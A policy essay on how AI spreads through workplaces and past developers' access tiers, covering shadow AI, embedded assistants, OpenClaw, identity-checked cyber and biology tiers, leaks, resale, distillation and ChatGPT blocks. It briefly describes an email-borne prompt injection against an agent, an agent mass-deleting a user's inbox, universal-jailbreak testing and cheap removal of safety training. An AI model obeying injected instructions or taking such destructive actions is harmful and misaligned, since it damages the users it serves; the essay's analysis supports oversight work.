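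None of this refutes the argument that AI will transform society slowly, because it does not depend on capable models being scarce. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still hold that human and organisational change will determine how fast this happens, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want society to rely less on aligning models and stopping their spread, and more on resilience, the ability to withstand harm.

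They offer another reason to doubt that access brings every dangerous capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is somewhat reassuring about harms that require original research, but less so about computer intrusion, where an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

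### Harms from average use and harms from a few users

How much shallow use should reassure anyone depends on the harm in question.

Some harms grow with average use. People may come to depend on chatbots and lose the skill of drafting a letter, or errors may slip into routine paperwork. If a million workers each send ten AI-drafted documents a week, and one document in a thousand contains a mistake that matters, there will be 10,000 such mistakes a week. Halving the workers' use would halve that number. The evidence that many people use AI but only lightly is therefore good news for harms of this kind.

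Restricting the most advanced models would do little to reduce such harms, because ordinary chatbots are enough to cause them. Employers can do more by training staff and checking their work. They may also turn occasional use into daily use, as the Danish comparison suggests.

Misuse is different because a few people can do most of the damage. Suppose one in a million of 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, intends serious harm. A developer's safeguards that stop 99% of them would still miss 12.

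If the 1,200 are fraudsters who would each steal about the same amount, the safeguards prevent 99% of the losses, and most people would call that a success. If they want to build a pathogen, a single success may be a catastrophe, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. If each person who gets through has an independent chance s of succeeding, and n people get through, that chance is

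P = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Chance that one person succeeds (s) | No safeguards, n = 1,200 | Safeguards stop 99%, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | 11% |
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 72% |

Safeguards that stop 99% of people are therefore very useful when the task remains hard even with AI's help, but much less so when the model makes it easy. They make a probable disaster unlikely at s = 0.1%, but at s = 10% a disaster is still more likely than not.

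These numbers are illustrative, and the real situation is probably worse in two ways. The 12 who get through would tend to be the most skilled and persistent of the 1,200, so their chance of success would be above average. And if the safeguards stop 99% of attempts rather than 99% of people, someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. On the other hand, few people who intend harm would have the materials or laboratory skills to make a pathogen, and a chatbot can't supply these.

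Fraud also shows that shallow use can be harmful. The most common task in the Turing Institute's survey was writing emails, and a model that can write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice can also write a fraudulent one. The capability needed for this kind of fraud has already reached nearly everyone, so developers can no longer reserve it for selected partners.

### Which version of the premise holds

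People who adopt AI on their own mostly use it to write emails and edit documents, so the premise is false if it means that most of them are taking up advanced capabilities. Only a small share use agents heavily, and that share is larger in organisations than among private individuals.

A weaker version of the argument holds. Individuals can obtain some capabilities of concern without anyone's approval, and a small minority already uses agents for long and complicated work. Misuse does not require many users, so that is enough. But this version covers only what developers have released to the public, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted access to it.

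The weaker version also makes workplace adoption less relevant to misuse than the argument implies. A fraudster working from home doesn't need an employer's approval to use AI, and would be just as dangerous if every employer had approved its AI tools in advance. Only the developer's gate can help against that person. The institution's gate matters for harms that grow with average use, where the open question is whether employers can see and shape what their staff are doing.

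## The institution's gate: procurement, bans and embedded AI

An employer can shape how its staff use AI only if it can see that use and act on it. According to the third premise, employers usually can't, because checkpoints inside institutions, the main one being procurement, miss the AI that people start using on their own.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Its lawyers read the data terms to find out where the supplier stores the recordings, how long it keeps them, whether it may train models on them and which other companies receive them. In the EU and the UK, the law requires a contract under which the supplier handles patients' data only on the hospital's instructions. Security staff check how people log in, what other hospital systems the software can reach and how quickly the supplier must report a breach.

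Doctors then test whether the software is fit for the task. They might run it in one clinic for a month and compare its notes with their own, looking for drugs it invented or allergies it left out. If the results are good enough, the hospital signs the contract and IT staff decide who gets an account. The test covers only the version the doctors tried, so the results may no longer hold if the supplier later replaces the underlying model.

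This process usually starts with a purchase, a new supplier, or an installation that needs an administrator's password, but AI can reach staff without any of them. A personal chatbot account is free and runs in a browser. Embedded AI can arrive in an update to a word processor that the hospital approved years ago. An employee can install a free agent under their own login.

### How many people use personal accounts

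Companies most often quote figures from publishers with something to sell. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on data from 2025, found that 67% of people who used AI services on company devices used non-corporate accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. In Netskope's analysis of its customers' internet traffic between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with managed accounts, which the employer provides and controls, rose from 25% to 62%.

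Gartner (2026) surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Among employees whose organisation gave them an AI tool, 88% said they also used personal AI tools for business tasks. In a smaller Australian survey by Gartner (2026), the figure was 86% among staff whose employers expected them to use AI.

| Publisher | What it sells | What it measures | Personal use |
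|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Telecoms and security services | Activity on company devices | 67% of AI users |
| Netskope | Software that inspects and filters company traffic | Its customers' traffic | 47% of AI users |
| Gartner | Research and advice for executives | What employees say they do | 88% of employees who have a company tool |

All three have a commercial interest in employers worrying about unapproved AI. Netskope's finding that personal use fell could ease that worry, but it also suggests that the company's filters work for its customers.

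Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), misdescribes one of the report's figures. The report found that 45% of employees used AI on company devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year before, counting approved and unapproved use together. The press release gives the same 45% as the share of employees using unapproved "shadow AI".

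The level of use is also uncertain. Netskope reports that 15% of people in its average customer organisation used AI apps each month. Verizon counted only people who used AI at least every 15 days, yet found a share three times as large. Their data come from different sets of companies, and they may not count the same services.

Survey wording also matters. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports on the computer maker Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations, in which up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department. Both this figure and Gartner's 88% could be true, because an employee may use a personal account with the IT department's knowledge. But the difference is a reason not to treat either figure as a measure of rule-breaking.

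### How managed and personal use can grow together

Netskope's percentages add up to more than 100 because some people have both kinds of account. That group grew from 4% to 9% of AI users. Subtracting it from each kind's percentage gives the share who used only that kind. Over the same year, the number of people using AI apps tripled in the average organisation.

| Accounts used | Share at the start | Share at the end | People at the start | People at the end |
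|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% | 74 | 114 |
| Managed only | 21% | 53% | 21 | 159 |
| Both | 4% | 9% | 4 | 27 |

In this office, the number of people with managed accounts rises from 25 to 186, and the number with personal accounts rises from 78 to 141. Because the share with personal accounts falls by about 40%, a manager who looks only at the percentages would think the problem was shrinking.

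Verizon's data suggest the same. If regular users were as likely as users overall to use non-corporate accounts, about 30% of all employees regularly used such accounts in 2025 (0.67 × 0.45), up from about 11% the year before (0.72 × 0.15).

The traffic data and Gartner's survey differ much more on how many people use both managed and personal tools. In Netskope's data, 9 of every 62 people with a managed account, or about 15%, also used a personal one. Gartner's figure is 88%. Much of the difference probably comes from phones, because Netskope can see only traffic that passes through its customers' systems, while employees answering Gartner's questions can count a chatbot they used on the train. Gartner's question could also capture people who used a personal tool once, whereas traffic data cover only use within a certain period.

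Netskope suggests that people keep personal accounts after their employer gives them an AI tool because company tools lack features or convenience. Habit may also matter. In a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, 89% of people who used AI for their job had first used it outside work. Gartner found that people who used both personal and company tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant time as people who used only company tools. That may mean personal tools are better, but people who are keen on AI are also more likely to have several tools and to find uses for them.

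The share of workplace AI use that goes through managed accounts varies widely by product. Akamai, another security company, found that 91% of workplace conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version inside Microsoft's office software, went through managed accounts. For ChatGPT and Claude, more than 60% went through personal accounts. Another 14% of all conversations used a work email address attached to a personal licence. An employer that counted email addresses would think it controlled these accounts, although its contract with the supplier would not cover them.

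### Embedded AI, where the vendor decides

User-led diffusion depends on people choosing to use a chatbot. With embedded AI, the vendor decides to add it, whether or not the users or their employer asked for it. In Rogers's terms, this resembles an authority decision, except that the decision-makers work for a different organisation from the users.

Two of the largest vendors did this in January 2025. Google added its Gemini assistant, which it had sold as an extra, to the business versions of Gmail and Docs and raised the subscription price. Microsoft added Copilot to its home subscriptions and charged American subscribers $3 a month more. That October, Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them clearly that they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

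Phones and messaging apps followed the same pattern. Apple's iOS 18.3 update, also in January 2025, automatically turned on its AI features on iPhones that could run them. In March 2025, Meta began adding its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe, where users could ignore the button but not remove it. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month used the assistant across its apps. That figure is weak evidence that a billion people chose to use it, because Meta had put the assistant in the search bar.

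Under ordinary procurement, staff don't get a product until somebody approves it, but they get embedded AI unless somebody objects. Microsoft announced that from October 2025 it would automatically install its Copilot app on Windows computers that had its office software, except in the European Economic Area, though administrators could opt out. A bank's IT department would probably have read the notice and decided whether to opt out, but a dental practice with four staff and no IT department probably would not.

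Even so, employers have more control over AI embedded in office software than over AI that staff use through personal accounts. Staff log in with work accounts, the contract's data terms may already cover the assistant, and an administrator can switch it off. But employers have not tested whether the assistant is fit for the work. For example, a hospital that approved a word processor for typing letters never checked whether the software's assistant could summarise a patient's history correctly.

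Vendors can also make the routes harder to tell apart. In autumn 2025 Microsoft began letting employees use Copilot from their home subscriptions on documents in their work accounts. The employee chooses and pays for the AI, and Microsoft lets it open the employer's files by default, but the employer's administrators can turn this off.

### Models inside other companies' products

A vendor can also change which model its product uses, and customers may not notice. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen warned that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

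One of their cases was Cursor, a popular coding tool. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor's maker built its main coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A firm that approved Cursor could therefore end up using a Chinese model without having considered one. The maker told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

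Airbnb's use is even less visible, because its customers come to the site to book a room. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the company runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

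Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The weights were free to download, so there was no purchase to trigger procurement. The committees noted that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. But DoorDash approved the models it deployed, so a company can have an approval step that doesn't depend on purchases. The committees also acknowledged that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data directly to China.

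The report is a political document by two Republican chairmen who want the United States to build its own open-weight models, but it rests partly on the companies' own records and answers. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an "AI bill of materials" among the report's recommendations. This would help buyers whatever they think of China, because a firm buying a coding tool could see which models it contains.

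### OpenClaw, an agent that staff install themselves

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the agent now called OpenClaw in November 2025. A user installs it on a computer, connects it to a model, and gives it access to, for example, email, files and messaging apps. They might ask it over WhatsApp to clear their inbox. OpenClaw passes the request to the model, runs the command the model returns, reports the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* compares OpenClaw to the model's hands.

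It spread very fast. Steinberger wrote in late January 2026 that the project had passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is a bookmark, so the count reflects programmers' interest rather than the number of people who installed it.

An agent like this can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts with the user's own permissions. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) cites experts who warned of a "lethal trifecta" of risks involving data, networks and content. The danger comes from the combination. If an agent can read an accountant's files, open emails from strangers and send messages, a stranger could email the accountant a hidden instruction to forward the payroll, and the agent might follow it. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make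 OpenClaw Safer to Use* describes an OpenClaw agent that began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta.

Some employers reacted within weeks. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the head of a startup called Massive told staff on 26 January to keep OpenClaw off company hardware and away from work accounts, before any of them had installed it. The restriction on work accounts matters because an agent on a home computer can still reach them. A Meta executive warned a team that they could lose their jobs for installing OpenClaw on work laptops. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among companies that banned it, though that entry is an AI-written summary. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) lists bans at the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and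 Danggeun.

China's response was divided. In March 2026, the central government warned agencies and state enterprises not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Yet Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms* reports that local governments in major technology and manufacturing regions had promoted it over the previous month. People on Chinese resale sites began offering paid help with removing OpenClaw, which suggests that some users had installed software they didn't know how to uninstall.

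These reactions show that institutions can notice a self-installed tool and make rules about it quickly, but not that staff obeyed. Employers have a better chance of enforcing rules against an agent than against a website, because they can stop people from installing programs on company laptops. Smaller additions, such as browser extensions, get past these controls more easily. Verizon found that in the average company more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and these often collect information about the pages users visit.

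By the time of Palazzolo's report, Nvidia and several startups were working on safer versions of OpenClaw for companies. If employers buy them, procurement teams will be able to examine this kind of agent, some months after staff first tried it.

### What bans on chatbots have changed

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school district in the US, blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, though individual schools could ask for access. Pupils could still use it at home, or on a phone with mobile data, so the block mostly affected pupils without a device of their own.

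The schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban that May. He wrote in the education news outlet Chalkbeat that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers. His case rested on the technology's promise, not on how many pupils had got round the block. The department had changed its mind about whether it wanted pupils to use ChatGPT. Banks's reasons don't show that it was unable to stop them, though many people cite the reversal as proof that bans don't work.

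In spring 2023, Samsung found that engineers had put confidential source code into ChatGPT, so it barred generative AI from company devices and internal networks. It also asked staff not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices, though it had no easy way to check whether they complied. Samsung was working on its own AI tools, and the ban was partly a stopgap until it could offer them.

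Many people ignore workplace bans on AI. In PagerDuty's survey, 66% of office professionals had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not allow it. But that figure includes anyone who did so even once, and it doesn't measure how often they would have used AI if they had been allowed to. A ban could cut use by three quarters even if most workers broke it at least once.

Employers' attitudes seem to affect chatbot use, given the gap between 41% and 93% in Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of Danish workplaces. The 41% comes from workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, including some where the employer had said nothing about them, so it is not an estimate of use under a ban. Use under a ban is probably lower, since non-users named employers' restrictions as a leading barrier.

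Netskope argues that blocking works well. About 90% of the organisations it studied block at least some AI apps, and the average one blocks ten. The number of AI apps Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number the average organisation uses rose only from six to eight.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most people need only one or two chatbots and few would have tried the other 1,600 apps even without a filter. Blocking is also imprecise for the apps they do want. Personal and company ChatGPT accounts use the same website, so an employer that blocks it blocks both. To block only personal accounts, the employer needs software that can tell which account a person has logged in with.

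### Doctors and medical-device approval

Medicine has a stricter gate than most workplaces, because regulators must clear many medical devices before anyone can sell them. In the EU and the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker states. A company that sells a program for spotting tumours in scans has to show regulators evidence that it works, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot does not, even if a doctor types in a patient's symptoms and asks what the disease might be.

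In 2024, Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners and found that 20% had used generative AI in their practice. Of those, 29% had used it to write documents after appointments and 28% to suggest possible diagnoses. Roughly one in twenty of all the doctors surveyed had therefore used chatbots to suggest diagnoses when no regulator had assessed them for that purpose.

The device rules apply to what companies sell. They leave what a doctor consults to professional judgement, as with a textbook or a colleague, so a doctor can consult a chatbot without anyone breaking them. A hospital could fill some of this gap by testing a chatbot on old cases for which it knows the right diagnosis, then telling doctors where the chatbot does badly. It would have little reason to do so unless it knew that its doctors were using one.

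Institutions can also fail to follow rules that clearly apply. In June 2025 NHS England warned health services that AI tools for transcribing consultations were in wide use even though some did not meet its standards. Companies had built these products for clinics, so the problem was that buyers had not checked them, rather than a gap in the definition of a device.

### Is an approved tool better than a ban?

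Security advisers often say that employers should offer staff a good AI tool instead of banning AI. Netskope's figures are consistent with this advice, since personal accounts lost share as managed accounts gained it. But most of the same organisations were also blocking apps, and no comparison group did only one or the other, so the shift could equally be due to providing managed accounts, blocking apps, or both.

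An approved tool also increases how many people use AI at all. In the Danish figures, 41 of 100 workers use a chatbot when their employer does nothing, and nearly all of them must be using personal accounts because the employer provides none. When the employer encourages chatbots, supplies one and trains people, 93 of 100 use one. Of those 100 workers, 44 would still have a personal account if Netskope's figure of 47% of AI users is right, or 88 if Gartner's figure of 88% of staff with a company tool is right.

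The numbers mix countries, years and definitions, so they are only a rough guide. But by either number, providing a tool does not reduce how many people use personal accounts. If it helps, it must be by reducing how much company data each person puts into those accounts.

Suppose each of the 41 workers puts company data into a personal account ten times a week, for a total of 410. With 88 workers who have both kinds of account, the total falls to 176 if each does so twice a week and rises to 440 if each does so five times. The break-even point is a little under five times a week. Gartner's survey counts people, not how often they do this, so it can't show which side of that point a real employer is on.

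Netskope reports that AI users tripled and prompts rose sixfold, while the number of times staff sent AI apps data prohibited by their employer's policy only doubled, to an average of 223 a month. Violations per prompt therefore fell by two thirds. Netskope doubts the improvement, because half of the organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI apps and so may not detect violations.

Permission alone may not produce much use. Gartner (2025) found that 37% of employees did not use AI they had access to because their co-workers weren't using it. An employer that only buys licences could find that many staff don't use the tool, while enthusiasts keep using their own.

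The better approach depends on what the institution is trying to prevent. An employer that wants to keep confidential data in tools covered by a contract needs an approved tool good enough that staff prefer it, and probably a block on personal accounts. If a school is worried that pupils will lose the ability to write an essay, an approved chatbot could make things worse, and a ban may help even if only some pupils obey it. An employer that wants to catch errors in routine work needs to know where staff use AI, and staff are less likely to admit to using it if they could lose their jobs for it.

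A proper test would assign the policies at random. A company with many branches could give some a good AI tool, block personal accounts in others, and do both in a third group, then compare how much sensitive data left each branch and how many errors reached customers. It would have to ask staff in confidence about AI use on their phones, because its network would not show that traffic.

The evidence so far supports the third premise for procurement, which most first use bypasses, and for anything staff do on their own phones, but not for company devices and work accounts. On those, employers have moved many users onto managed accounts within a year and can block much of the remaining use. An employer can therefore recover a good deal of control over ordinary AI use at work, but only after that use has begun.

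## The developer's gate: tiers, identity checks and leakage

A worker who gets around an employer's filter still needs the company that runs the model to respond. According to the fourth premise, this second gate, the developer's, holds only briefly, because access leaks and substitutes appear. These are separate problems, since access can leak even when no rival model exists, and preventing every leak is useless if a rival gives the same capability away.

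### Degrees of access

Solaiman describes model release as a gradient of six levels, instead of the common split between open and closed, based on generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. One level is access through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example at its first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except perhaps read an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
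| Gradual or staged | Use a smaller version, or wait their turn | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own interface | The image generator Midjourney |
| API | Connect their own programs to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model, without getting everything that went into it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Download everything, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

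Towards the open end, outsiders can study a system more easily and the developer has less control over it. Staged release fits the list awkwardly, because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe what people get. A developer can also restrict who gets access at several of these levels. For example, it might open a hosted model to anyone or only to applicants it has approved.

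Shevlane's structured access combines two kinds of control and works best at the hosted and API levels. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the use controls by changing the model or building their own copy. Use controls depend on these, because a filter does little good if the user can delete it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

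A developer can build use controls into the model or the access procedure, and can loosen them whenever it likes. For GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. In 2021 it wanted to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, although a chatbot that answered only maths questions would probably have been acceptable. In November 2022 it released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public.

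### Why personal accounts don't get round this gate

A teacher who opens a chatbot account without telling the school is still subject to the provider's identity checks, filters, logs and usage limits. User-led diffusion gives the provider more customers without removing any of these controls.

Controls become cruder as the number of customers grows. Nobody can read the requests of a billion people, so the provider runs automatic filters and keeps logs that staff can search when something looks wrong.

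The provider also sees which account is being used rather than who is using it. If a travel company builds a hosted model into its app, the provider can see what travellers ask but may know only the travel company's name. If someone buys an account and sells access to strangers, the provider may likewise know only the buyer's name. Embedded AI and resale therefore weaken the gate more than ordinary personal accounts do.

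### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic began its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with just over 50 organisations and later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

In June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters in Mythos 5. It planned to give some biology researchers a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry ones.

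Before this design, an outsider who wanted to use Mythos Preview needed an account that Anthropic had approved. After June, every Fable 5 customer was using the same underlying model, and only the filters kept them from its restricted capabilities.

The evidence that the filters resist attack comes mainly from tests Anthropic ran or arranged. Anthropic reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such techniques completely, so it wants them to be slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use them widely. It keeps all requests to these models for 30 days to help catch them.

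In October 2026 Anthropic opened a more formal route for security work. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
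| Main checks | Photo ID, business details for organisations, description of the work | Also evidence of the team's record or qualifications | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals have to show an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, not a photocopy or a digital licence. For Red Team Access, a testing firm might show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public register. But for some other requirements, including background checks on staff, organisations only have to attest that they comply, so a dishonest applicant could lie.

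Within six months, access to Mythos models had widened from about 50 hand-picked organisations to any researcher who could pass an identity check and describe suitable work. Anthropic still blocks some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

### OpenAI's tiers for security and biology

OpenAI chose wider access from the start. While Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, OpenAI was adding levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gave users more capabilities if they completed stronger verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

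OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differed in May 2026. Suppose a security engineer wants to test a repair by demonstrating the published software flaw it is meant to fix. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write the demonstration and offered safer help, such as a tool that finds outdated versions. For an approved user, the same model wrote the demonstration but refused to run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would do that. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

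By late November 2026, OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak and divided it into Blue and Red. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely. After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular people or projects.

A user may need a higher tier when a more capable model comes out. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but has no effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red. OpenAI's most specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval even for organisations that already have Red.

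GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model family for the life sciences, has a stricter gate. At its launch in April 2026, only qualified companies and institutions in the US could apply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists what they had to show: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure system that only approved staff could use. In September OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide.

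OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research covers more advanced biology, gives access to newer models, and requires a further review. Labs at American universities have their own route, but approval for one lab doesn't extend to the rest of the university. There is no route for individuals, so an amateur biologist can't get access by showing a passport, as an amateur security researcher can.

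Both companies restrict intermediaries. OpenAI bans approved customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for others. Security firms may use Anthropic's higher tiers for clients if Anthropic approves the service separately, but the clients may not send requests to the model themselves. These rules are meant to ensure that whoever sends requests belongs to the organisation that holds the account.

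### How much has leaked

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group had been building simple websites. CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, had no access at the time. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access reached beyond a contractor's systems.

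Outsiders reached the model on the first day, so the gate failed if its aim was to keep them out. If the aim was to give defenders a head start, the known damage was small, because the only reported use was by a few people building websites. But these are only the users who chose to talk to a journalist, and anyone planning an attack would have had good reason to keep quiet.

David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, so a leak "was bound to happen". The arithmetic supports him. If each approved person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 2.5% with 25 people, 7% with 75, and over 99% with 5,000. This favours capping the number of users, as Anthropic later did. But the caps apply to each organisation separately, so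 a leak would again be almost certain with a hundred organisations of 75 users each.

Lindner also inferred that China already had the model. This is a guess, but a reasonable one to plan for, since a state has far more resources than a chat group.

Resale is a more organised kind of leakage. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This doesn't show how many attackers used resold access and how many used open-weight models. The agency also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave them no new capability.

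A reseller's customers avoid the original provider's identity check, because the provider knows only the name on the reseller's account. If their requests still go to that provider, its filters apply and it can still keep logs. Closing the account stops them until the reseller opens another.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can leak a capability without giving anyone the stronger model itself. In September 2026, three US security agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were using distillation on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is not itself illegal, and developers widely use it on their own models.

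*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It also quotes an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons. A perfect defence against distillation would delay rivals a great deal if the official is right, but much less if the other two are.

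Unlike an outsider with a borrowed account, a company that has distilled a provider's model still has the distilled model after the provider cuts off its access. If the company publishes the weights, people can use them without passing anyone's access checks.

### What happened when ChatGPT was blocked

Reports of leaks show that some people get past a developer's restrictions, but not how many give up. Two studies of blocks on ChatGPT come closer to measuring that.

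At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this sudden block to study over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They measured how much code each person published on GitHub, then compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to separate the ban's effect from Europe-wide changes.

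Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% over the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared internet searches and traffic in Italy with those in a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar pattern before the ban. Interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks rose significantly in Italy.

Output may have recovered after two days because people found a way round the block, but programmers could also have switched to another AI tool or gone back to working without one. The size of the fall is also in doubt. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists studied over 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither paper establishes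 what share of Italian users got round the block.

The second study, *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), looked at countries where the block lasted. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in several countries, including China and Russia. The study examined scientific preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. If the block kept scientists in those countries from using ChatGPT, few of their preprints should contain traces of it.

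Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". Bao and colleagues had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before its release, trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on preprints from three large collections. By August 2023, about 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use. Use was 7.7% higher in countries without official access to ChatGPT than in countries with it.

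The block didn't cause people to use ChatGPT more. Scientists in China and Russia often write in a second language, so they have more to gain from a program that edits English. Bao and colleagues partly accounted for this by comparing Asian countries where demand should be similar, and still found higher use where ChatGPT was unavailable. Chinese alternatives don't explain the difference, which appeared before the first major one was widely available.

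The study can't show that the block had no effect, because use might have been even higher without it. A co-author abroad could also have polished some of the abstracts. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that leaks will stay small. These were ordinary scientists who wanted help with their English, and enough of them got it to make the block hard to detect in the data.

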